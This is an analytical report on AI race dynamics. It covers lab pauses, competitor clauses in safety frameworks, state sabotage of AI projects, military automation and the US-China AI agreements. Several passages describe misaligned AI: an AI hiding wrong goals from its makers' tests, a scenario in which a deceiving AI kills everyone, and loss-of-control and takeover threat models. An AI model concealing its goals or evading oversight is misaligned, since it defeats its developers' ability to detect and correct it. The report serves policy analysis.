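Anthropic's latest delay is the clearest example of restraint because Amodei says no accident forced it. He wrote that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models because it had decided to require better alignment and security first. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

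Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's index partly supports him. Six weeks of progress on that index nearly equals the gap between Astra and Anthropic's best model in September.

The loss will be that large only if Anthropic's other work stops too, and the company can improve its existing models and design later ones while pretraining is on hold. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Amodei's statement that the company could extend the pause fits a real pause better than a fake one, but outsiders can't check what Anthropic had originally scheduled.

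Anthropic may also have expected to lose little ground to OpenAI, which since July had stopped some of its training for up to 25 days and kept its largest run on hold for longer. The two companies could stay nearly tied without an agreement if they slowed by similar amounts.

Amodei announced a smaller step that applies directly to internal deployment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company regards the delay as an experiment and a first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

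The amount of work a company loses by waiting depends on how much faster the new model would make research than the previous model does. If research would be 10% faster, the company loses the equivalent of 1.4 days' work at the old pace. If it would be 50% faster, the loss is seven days' work, and if the pace would triple, the loss is four weeks' work. The rule therefore delays research only a little now, but would delay it most during a takeoff, when a rival might be about to overtake the company.

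Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. This would reduce the risk of customers misusing them, but it could widen the gap between public and internal models, so that outsiders would know even less about how close the race was.

Amodei presents all of this as part of a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them. He says Anthropic asks recruits who chose it because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few people have done so. He admits that the approach works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field.

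Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this makes matters worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that this pushes others to do both. He considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei accepts in a footnote that a company can set a good example without being in the lead, so setting an example is a weak reason for Anthropic to stay in the lead. Amodei has other reasons, such as keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first.

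### Clauses about what competitors do

Each of the three leading American companies has published a safety framework that sets out which precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. In all three frameworks, the company states that its precautions may depend on what other companies do.

OpenAI's clause about rivals is the most specific. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards for a model with "Critical" capability during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But if a rival develops or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change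 wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Google DeepMind left itself more discretion than OpenAI did. The February 2025 version of its framework described its precautions as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It didn't include a list of conditions like OpenAI's.

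Anthropic has changed its position the most. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A year later, Anthropic added that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

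Both versions also committed Anthropic to pausing its own training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original requirement to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

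Anthropic gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. An executive told Time magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

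Anthropic kept its existing protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company turned some of its more demanding targets, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the industry. Anthropic added regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding safety goals. It also promised to match a competitor's precautions if they were more effective than its own and it could adopt them at a similar cost. GovAI's first reaction was still "rather negative". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

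Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. When version 3.0 came out, Time described one such commitment, under which Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

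Under a promise like that, both laboratories in the opening case would consider themselves bound to delay, because each thinks it is two months ahead. If they found out that they were level, neither would feel bound. OpenAI's old promise to assist a rival wouldn't restrain two tied developers either.

### Realism, or permission to race?

Defenders of these clauses argue that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful. Another comment on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with invented numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. Tan's saviour premium rests on the same reasoning, which fails if Anthropic is wrong about being the safer company.

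OpenAI's condition for relaxing its safeguards is that doing so mustn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Whether a company can meet that condition depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a rival's unprotected model carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe, while OpenAI's model carries a 1% risk with full safeguards and 5% with weaker ones.

If the danger is that a terrorist will use AI to make a weapon, the rival's model may already provide everything the terrorist needs. The overall risk could then be 10% whichever safeguards OpenAI uses, and relaxing them would do no extra harm. If the danger is that each model might escape its developer's control, and the two risks are independent, the overall risk is

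1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.01) = 10.9%

with full safeguards and 14.5% with weaker ones. Relaxing them would add 3.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 4 it would add if the rival didn't exist. A careless rival is therefore a much better excuse for weakening protections against misuse than for weakening protections against loss of control.

The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival would also limit the undercutting in the 2013 model. If one company drops from a safety level of 0.9 to 0.5, a second company with OpenAI's clause can drop only to just above 0.5. The first company couldn't then use the same clause to go lower, because it would have to stay above the second. The least careful company would still determine how low the other could go, and the clause doesn't restrict a company that hasn't adopted it.

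A company also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. In a near-tie, these people would have to judge a rival's secret precautions quickly, and their company would benefit if they found those precautions weak.

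The companies' behaviour since then doesn't fit the most cynical reading. Although OpenAI was in a close race with Anthropic, it didn't invoke its competitor clause in its August statement, and it slowed work on Astra as its framework required. Anthropic removed the rule that might have forced it to delay its next model, but postponed the model anyway nine months later. But outsiders could hold OpenAI to a published rule, whereas Anthropic's leaders could have decided against the delay.

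These delays were also short, and the companies made them while they could still expect to catch up. The delays are therefore weak evidence of what either company would do if six weeks might decide who reached AGI first. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) lists other pressures to keep moving, including the need to earn back AI spending forecast to exceed $7 trillion over five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that staff at the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop.

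### The same company without a rival

It is hard to measure how much a close rival changes a company's behaviour, because no one can observe the same company releasing the same model both with and without one. OpenAI comes closest to offering this comparison. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 when it was well ahead, but reportedly gave testers only days in 2025, when several companies were close behind. Pressure from rivals could explain the difference, but by then OpenAI had also automated more of its tests and was releasing models more often, usually with smaller improvements, and many of its safety researchers had left. Any of these changes could have shortened testing even without a close rival.

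It is also hard to tell how competition affected the pauses. Without Anthropic close behind, OpenAI might have stopped for three months in September instead of 11 days, or it might still have stopped for 11 days because the repairs took that long. Having a rival could even have made a pause more likely, if OpenAI worried about losing customers to a company with a better safety record.

Public evidence is also a biased sample. Companies announce their pauses, while news of shortened tests usually comes from unhappy staff. A company that quietly finished all its tests on time would appear in neither group. Most of the detailed reports concern OpenAI and Anthropic, so we learn little from them about xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers, who may be under more pressure to catch up. Safety can also be an excuse for a pause. Liu reports that some people online wondered whether companies would start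 citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly, since nobody outside could tell the difference.

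## Would a state attack a rival that is about to reach AGI first?

A company that is losing the race can hurry, copy its rival or lobby its government. A state can also hack or bomb the rival's data centres. It could have two reasons to attack, and a near-tie strengthens one while weakening the other.

### Two reasons to strike early

The economist Thomas Schelling described what he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

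Fear of a surprise attack can make an attack more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a surprise attack does 60 units of harm to its victim, and striking first prevents it. A government also loses something by striking first. It knows its own loss, but thinks its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each government also sees a 10% chance that its rival is aggressive and will attack regardless. That chance makes the expected harm from waiting 6, so a government would strike if it would lose less than 6 by doing so. Allowing for such governments raises the chance of attack to about 15%, which leads governments that would lose up to 9 to strike too, and so on. The chance settles at 22%. If a surprise attack does 120 units of harm instead, the chance keeps rising until every government would strike.

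The other reason to attack first is that a rising power can't credibly promise not to use its future strength, as the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war today and would lose 20 from the fighting whoever won, so each expects 30 from war. B is about to build AGI, after which A would have almost no chance of winning. B could offer A a permanent share of 40 and keep 60, which both would prefer to war. But A knows that nothing would force B to honor the deal once it had AGI, so A attacks now.

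*Against racing to AGI* applies this reasoning to AI. If states believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have an incentive to go to war to stop a rival from getting it, especially if the rival can't commit to restraint.

Fearon's problem is worse when one side is pulling ahead. Suppose the first state to build AGI gets the whole prize, worth 100. A state that expects 30 from war should attack only if its chance of winning the race is below 30%. In an exact tie, each state has a 50% chance, so both would rather keep racing.

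A state that is only a few months behind its rival can still end up in this situation. In Gan's takeoff model, a constant three-month lag becomes a much larger gap in capability during the last six months, so a government that felt almost level could become desperate within months.

A close race does not reduce Schelling's fear, and may increase it, because each side has a project worth destroying and the means to destroy the other's. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Secret hacking could also lead both sides to expect to win, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems.

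The state that is ahead might also attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two examples from the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the likely attacker was ahead and stood to lose its advantage. By the same reasoning, the United States might be tempted to sabotage a Chinese AGI project that was closing the gap.

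Neither attack took place. These calculations depend heavily on how much damage war would do, and nuclear weapons increase it. If war did 200 in damage to each side instead of 20, A would expect to lose 150 by fighting and would be better off losing the race. Sabotage short of war would do the attacker much less harm, so it is the more plausible form of attack.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

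Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an idea they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

States would watch for a rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on power through AI. The main warning sign is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research with no human involvement. They imagine one AI that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

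If a state builds AGI and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals may be at its mercy. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the AGI project before it finishes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly aggressive ways to do so.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages, or hacking its employees' phones |
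| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, corrupting training data, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, or disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once, or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Spying on most AI companies would take only one undisclosed flaw in an iPhone or in Slack, the messaging service. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes sabotage easy to disguise.

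The next step in the argument is that defence is much harder. No above-ground data centre can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and harder to expand, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also sabotage it during construction. A state that understood this would expect any bid for dominance to fail, and so wouldn't make one.

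A threat of sabotage might deter a country even if the sabotage would probably fail. In the game by RAND's Abraham and colleagues, when accelerating causes an expected harm of 20, a country gets a payoff of 60 by accelerating alone and 50 if both countries hold back. Suppose successful sabotage removes that harm but leaves the accelerating country with a one-in-five chance of building AGI first, worth 20. Accelerating is then not worthwhile if the chance of successful sabotage is above one in four. This assumes that the rival is willing to carry out the threat and that doing so doesn't start a war.

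Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a standoff that already exists, and deny that they are calling for attacks. They also think the standoff needs to be maintained, and want an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, similar to the 1972 agreement in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They propose building data centres far from cities, telling rivals in advance what kinds of attack to expect, and giving inspectors access so that states don't have to rely on spies. The standoff is supposed to allow time for a slow, internationally supervised path to superintelligence.

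### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

A state relying on MAIM has to act before its rival finishes, based on what it thinks the rival is about to build, whereas a nuclear power can carry out its threat after an attack, when there is little doubt about what has happened.

It is hard to know how close a rival is to AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of its capabilities are often wrong. A data centre that runs a chatbot one day could run automated research the next. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states could combine spying with inspections, possibly using AI inspectors that report only whether a site is following the rules.

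Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of making a bid for dominance in any year. Suppose also that spies would detect 90% of bids, but would raise the alarm in 5% of years without one. Only 27% of alarms would then be real. A government might act on those odds to slow down a training run, but surely not to bomb a nuclear power.

Sabotage is easy to hide, which also causes problems for deterrence. A developer whose training run has failed may not know if a rival caused it. The developer may mistake sabotage for a software bug and carry on undeterred, or its government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a state can make the general threat known and still leave the victim of a particular attack unsure what caused the failure.

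States would also have trouble deciding what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues define an intelligence recursion as fully autonomous AI research, as distinct from AI that assists human researchers. Companies are likely to cross that line gradually, as AI takes over more of their research. A rival could object to any further step, but might not think any single step worth a war. The escalation ladder describes what kinds of attack states should expect, but not when the attacks should begin. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining such thresholds among the problems that have no neat technical solution.

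Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over apparently harmless research. In support, they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's RAND working paper on the risk of preventive attack and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. They add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them slower to see the danger of losing control but also less likely to start a war over it.

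A state might go to war, especially if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war, and a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. In a fast takeoff, though, clear evidence of rapid self-improvement might appear only in the last few months, so an attack would have to work quickly.

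It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. Rendall and colleagues aren't sure that cyberattacks would stop a project. They cite differing views in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in a RAND commentary on it by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, and in an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. A developer can keep copies of its code and weights and spread its work over many sites. If each successful attack delayed the leader by three months, a rival seven months behind would need three successes to get ahead, while the leader improved its defences after each one.

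There are strong arguments against fortifying data centres, but dispersing them is easier because it uses ordinary buildings. An attacker would then have to hit many targets, and Hendrycks and colleagues place such an attack at the top of their escalation ladder. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects can resist sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone and would be unstable.

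A near-tie makes sabotage more practical because both sides have similar tools. When one side pulls away, the follower has more reason to attack but may be less able to do so by hacking. Chinese models already seem to be further behind in hacking than in most other areas. China would still have spies and missiles, but a follower that can no longer succeed covertly has to choose between a dangerous open attack and not attacking.

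A threatened state might also respond by hurrying. Suppose a project needs 12 more months and faces a 10% chance each month that a rival disables it for good. It has a 28% chance of finishing. If skipping safety tests cuts the remaining time to six months, that chance rises to 53%. The threat of attack gives the developer another reason to rush, and a reason to hide its work.

A much stronger threat wouldn't have this effect. If the monthly chance of being disabled were 60%, even the six-month project would have only a 0.4% chance of finishing, so there would be little point in starting. MAIM could therefore work as Hendrycks and colleagues hope if sabotage were nearly certain to succeed. If sabotage only sometimes works, which seems more realistic, the threat may make developers less careful. Inspections could help, since a state that can prove it isn't making a bid for dominance has less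 reason to rush.

Covert sabotage seems much more likely than an open attack because it is cheaper, deniable, and can start before anyone agrees on a red line. An open attack becomes plausible mainly if a government sees a rival getting too far ahead to catch and believes that rival would dominate it permanently.

The attack might target Taiwan rather than an AI project. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and China claims the island. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an invasion would damage Western AI more than Chinese AI, because China has spent heavily on making its own chips. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, though they don't predict an invasion for the sake of AI.

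### Putting untested AI into the armed forces

A state can also deploy AI pre-emptively, as a company might with a product, by giving it military powers before testing it properly. Its generals may fear that a rival with automated weapons will react in seconds while they are still waiting for approval.

Hendrycks and colleagues think more military AI is essential, but they warn that human control could shrink to an officer clicking "accept, accept, accept". They describe a "flash war", named after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which a small mistake by an AI sets off a series of reprisals before anyone can intervene. They would require human approval for severe or escalatory attacks, but are less concerned about requiring it for each minor engagement.

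One side's caution gives it little protection if the other side is careless. Suppose each country's system handles 500 tense incidents a year and wrongly orders an attack in one in a thousand. A human who checks the orders catches 95% of these mistakes.

| Who checks the orders | Chance of at least one mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|
| Humans on both sides | 5% |
| Humans on one side only | 41% |
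| Nobody | 63% |

The numbers are invented, and a tired officer with thirty seconds to decide would catch far fewer than 95%. But they show why a country might decide that its own checks weren't worth the delay. Once its rival has automated, the risk is already 41%, and the country adds 22 percentage points if it automates too.

The worst case would be automated nuclear launch. The Soviet Union built a system known as "Dead Hand" to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. Several countries have given assurances about keeping humans in control of launch decisions, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would honor them. They think automation could appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. A state that fears for its deterrent would then hand those decisions to software just when a false alarm is most dangerous.

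AI might make some of these decisions more rationally than a frightened human would. But Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne's argument that in the Cuban missile crisis, an AI that assumed everyone would act rationally might have made mistakes that the officials avoided. An adversary could also trick the AI, and testing for that takes time because testers have to anticipate the enemy's tricks.

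This kind of haste doesn't require AGI, or even a belief that AGI is near. It also makes the other dangers worse. A government has more reason to fear a surprise attack if its rival can strike within seconds, and it will find it harder to judge who would win if it can't tell how well the rival's AI works.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Only the September meeting produced matching written commitments on AI.

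According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China and the United States agreed to set up an AI dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists the same two steps in nearly the same words. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still uses "AI".

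The agreed text gives little detail. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A working channel could still be useful if a training run failed and one government suspected sabotage, or if an AI agent attacked foreign computers without orders. Xinhua also reported that the two militaries planned to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

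The claims about the November meeting go further than the published text. On 20 November, the day after the leaders met, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. A Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

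China's account doesn't confirm this. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view and doesn't mention military AI. China may well accept what Bessent described, but his interview is weak evidence that Beijing has committed to it.

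It is also unclear what the pledge would cover. Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. The narrower version covers the severe attacks for which Hendrycks and colleagues most want human approval, but a flash war could start with something smaller. Secretly corrupting a rival's training run might not count as a major military operation either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

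Neither September's text nor Bessent's description of November's talks rules out sabotaging a rival's AI project or defines what kind of project would justify sabotage. Bessent said competition had nothing to do with the military pledge. According to AsiaOne, he said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Four days earlier, his government had again tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

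## Is one developer with a long lead safer than several in a near-tie?

A developer with a month's lead can't do much about a failed test except release the system anyway or give up first place. A year's lead would give it time to stop, find the fault, retrain the system and test it again.

Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of containing a flaw that would cause a catastrophe. Each round of testing and repair takes two months and has a 40% chance of removing the flaw. A developer with a one-month lead can't finish one round before its rival catches up, so the risk stays at 50%. A developer with a year's lead can finish six rounds, which cuts the risk to about 2%.

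These invented numbers make the long lead look safer than it is, because they assume that every round is as likely to succeed as the last. Daniel Kokotajlo explained in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. If half of all such flaws were invisible to every test, six rounds would still leave a risk of 26%.

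### How much safety a lead can buy

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes the choice facing a fictional company, OpenBrain, that is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. The scenario has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing and uses its superintelligence to build robots quickly, but the AI is deceiving its makers and eventually kills everyone. In the other, the government merges the leading projects and brings in outside researchers, who switch to a design that keeps the AI's reasoning readable.

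The second ending is weak evidence that a months-long lead is enough. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz describes the ending as more like a "hail mary pass" than a strategy, and says it was written to show that success was possible in theory.

The same group has since sorted the options into lettered plans. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, and Plan C is to "burn the lead". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen worked out Plan C in rough notes, summarised in the online post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*. They assume that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and will accept a costly delay of several months.

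Under Plan C, the company keeps making its AI more capable until it can do all AI and safety research. The company stops there and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. It then lets the AI take over and manage further development. The company has to save part of its lead for this last stage, because the AI will also need time to work carefully.

Greenblatt and Larsen would pause this late because better AI makes safety research faster. A six-month pause would yield 18 months' worth of work if AI made that research three times as productive, and five years' worth if it made it ten times as productive. The actual gain could be much smaller, since people still have to check the results. The company also runs some risk of losing control before the pause.

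Even so, they think a misaligned AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. Kokotajlo also thinks a few months is too short because the work will probably take more than a year. He prefers Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence by about a decade, but he still puts the chance of total catastrophe under it at roughly 15%.

Amodei is more hopeful and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He compares slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models then were too simple to teach researchers much about today's dangers.

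By any of these estimates, current leads are short, both among American companies and between the United States and China. Giving the leading developer a one-year lead would require speeding it up or slowing its rivals down.

### Would the leader stop?

Greenblatt and Larsen recommend Plan C but expect companies to do something "much less reasonable". They also consider the option of a company pausing, letting its rivals overtake it and giving them its safety research. They think people may one day see this as the obviously right choice, but also that chief executives would push strongly against it.

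OpenAI's conduct in September supports their doubts. Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released Astra the same month, and its pauses lasted only days or weeks.

The evidence from past leaders with long leads is mixed. OpenAI did not rush GPT-4, but the United States built most of its early missiles after learning that it was far ahead of the Soviet Union.

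A willing leader may also not know how long its lead is. If its rivals keep their best models private, it might estimate its lead at between two and ten months. To be sure of staying ahead, it could use only two months, even if its lead turned out to be longer.

A pause may shrink the leader's lead less than it seems if the follower depends on the leader's work. Greenblatt and Larsen argue that if China's progress came mostly from stolen American models and methods, an early American slowdown would sacrifice almost none of the American lead, because China would slow down too. Kokotajlo makes a similar argument. The argument is much weaker when the follower is a company that makes most of its own discoveries.

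### When a follower gambles

The case for a long lead also depends on the follower waiting while the leader runs its tests. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a follower that may take a desperate risk instead.

Two states compete for a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and in every period each has the same chance of moving up a level. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can win safely. Below that, it can wait or try to win with what it has. Such an attempt may win the race, cause a disaster that hits both states, or have no effect, in which case the race continues.

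A state at level 2 can use its most powerful version of the technology or a weaker one that it understands better. The best version a state at level 1 can use is the weaker one, and this is riskier than when a level 2 state uses it, because the level 1 state understands it less well. If both states try to use the technology in the same period, the more powerful version goes first, and a coin toss decides the order if the versions are equally powerful. Each state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −*e* if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the enmity between the states.

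Suppose, using invented numbers, that the weaker version fizzles half the time. It causes a disaster 30% of the time if a level-1 state uses it and 2% of the time if a level-2 state does. The most powerful version at level 2 fizzles 20% of the time and causes a disaster 30% of the time.

A follower at level 1 that is bound to lose if it waits can expect −*e*. If it gambles, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 30% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of fizzling and then losing, so it can expect −0.3 − 0.5*e*. At an enmity of 0.5, waiting is better (−0.5 against −0.55). At 0.75, gambling is better (−0.675 against −0.75). In general, a follower in this position gambles if

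*e* × (chance that the attempt doesn't fizzle) > chance of disaster.

The next table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster in the full model, using these numbers and a 25% chance of moving up a level each period.

| Enmity | Leader at level 2, follower at level 1 | Both at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 3.5% |

At the lowest enmity, everyone waits for level 3. At an enmity of 0.1, a leader still waits, but two tied states each try the safer version. At 0.5, a leader tries it too, while the follower holds back. At 0.75, the follower gambles, and the leader responds by using its most powerful version to finish first. Two tied states at 0.75 still use the safer version, because each has an even chance of winning without gambling.

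Stafford and colleagues find this pattern more generally. A gap is more dangerous than a tie if enmity is high and the follower has a decent chance of winning from behind. If either is low, a tie is more dangerous, unless enmity is so low that nobody takes any risk.

A long enough lead can also make it pointless for a follower to gamble. In the example with enmity at 0.75, a follower otherwise certain to lose would hold back if its attempt had less than a 10% chance of winning and the same 30% chance of disaster. The most dangerous follower is therefore one that can win only by taking more risk and is close enough for the gamble to seem worthwhile.

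This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which tied teams drop all precautions. The teams in that model act only once and can always overtake a rival by being slightly less careful. Here the states can wait to learn more, and they have to accept a much larger risk to get ahead of a tied rival.

The result for ties is also a best case, because Stafford and colleagues study the equilibrium with the lowest risk. With the same numbers and an enmity of 0.75, two tied states have a second equilibrium, in which each uses its most powerful version because it expects the other to do the same. The risk is then 37%, almost as high as with a desperate follower. In this example, a tie is much safer than a gap only if the rivals expect each other to be careful.

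Stafford and colleagues find similar patterns when no knowledge level is completely safe and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. In a three-state race, having two leaders and one follower can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader.

It is harder to say which real followers would gamble. A follower in an AGI race could gamble by handing research to an AI it barely understands, and a state could also try sabotage. By the end of Gan's takeoff, a rival three months behind has about half the leader's capability, and nobody knows whether that is enough for a gamble to succeed.

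A leader could try to calm its rivals by sharing its safety research, but Stafford and colleagues warn that this can backfire. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses the most powerful version if it has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research cuts that chance to just below 17%, both states use it from the start, and the overall risk goes up. Much larger safety improvements do make the race safer.

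### One winner, or several who can watch each other

Suppose the follower waits and the leader makes its AI safe. One company then controls AGI that follows instructions, and no one else has anything comparable. Greenblatt and Larsen list ways it might stop less careful rivals from building a dangerous superintelligence. It could share its safety methods with them, outpace them, ask for regulation or sabotage them. They note that sabotage could extend to taking over the world.

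Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, wrote in January that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). These companies control large data centres, know best how to use the most advanced models, and in some cases may be able to influence hundreds of millions of users.

Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies could take over everybody's jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret. A slight bias in a popular chatbot could swing an election without anyone noticing, and later, whoever commanded armies of robots would hold power directly.

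His remedy is to let many companies in several countries reach the same level and make them publish how they train their models. Outsiders could then check a model's values, and customers could leave a company that tried to manipulate them.

This isn't an argument for the kind of near-tie that exists now. Kokotajlo objects to an oligopoly as well as a monopoly, and two or three secretive companies can't easily check one another. An agreement also stops the equal developers he describes from racing to superintelligence.

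Having more developers also means more chances of losing control. If each of three developers has an independent 10% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 27%. A single developer with the same 10% risk would be safer only if its chance of abusing its power were below about 19%, assuming that abuse and loss of control are equally bad. A leader that used its time well could bring its risk of losing control below 10%, which would strengthen the case for a single developer.

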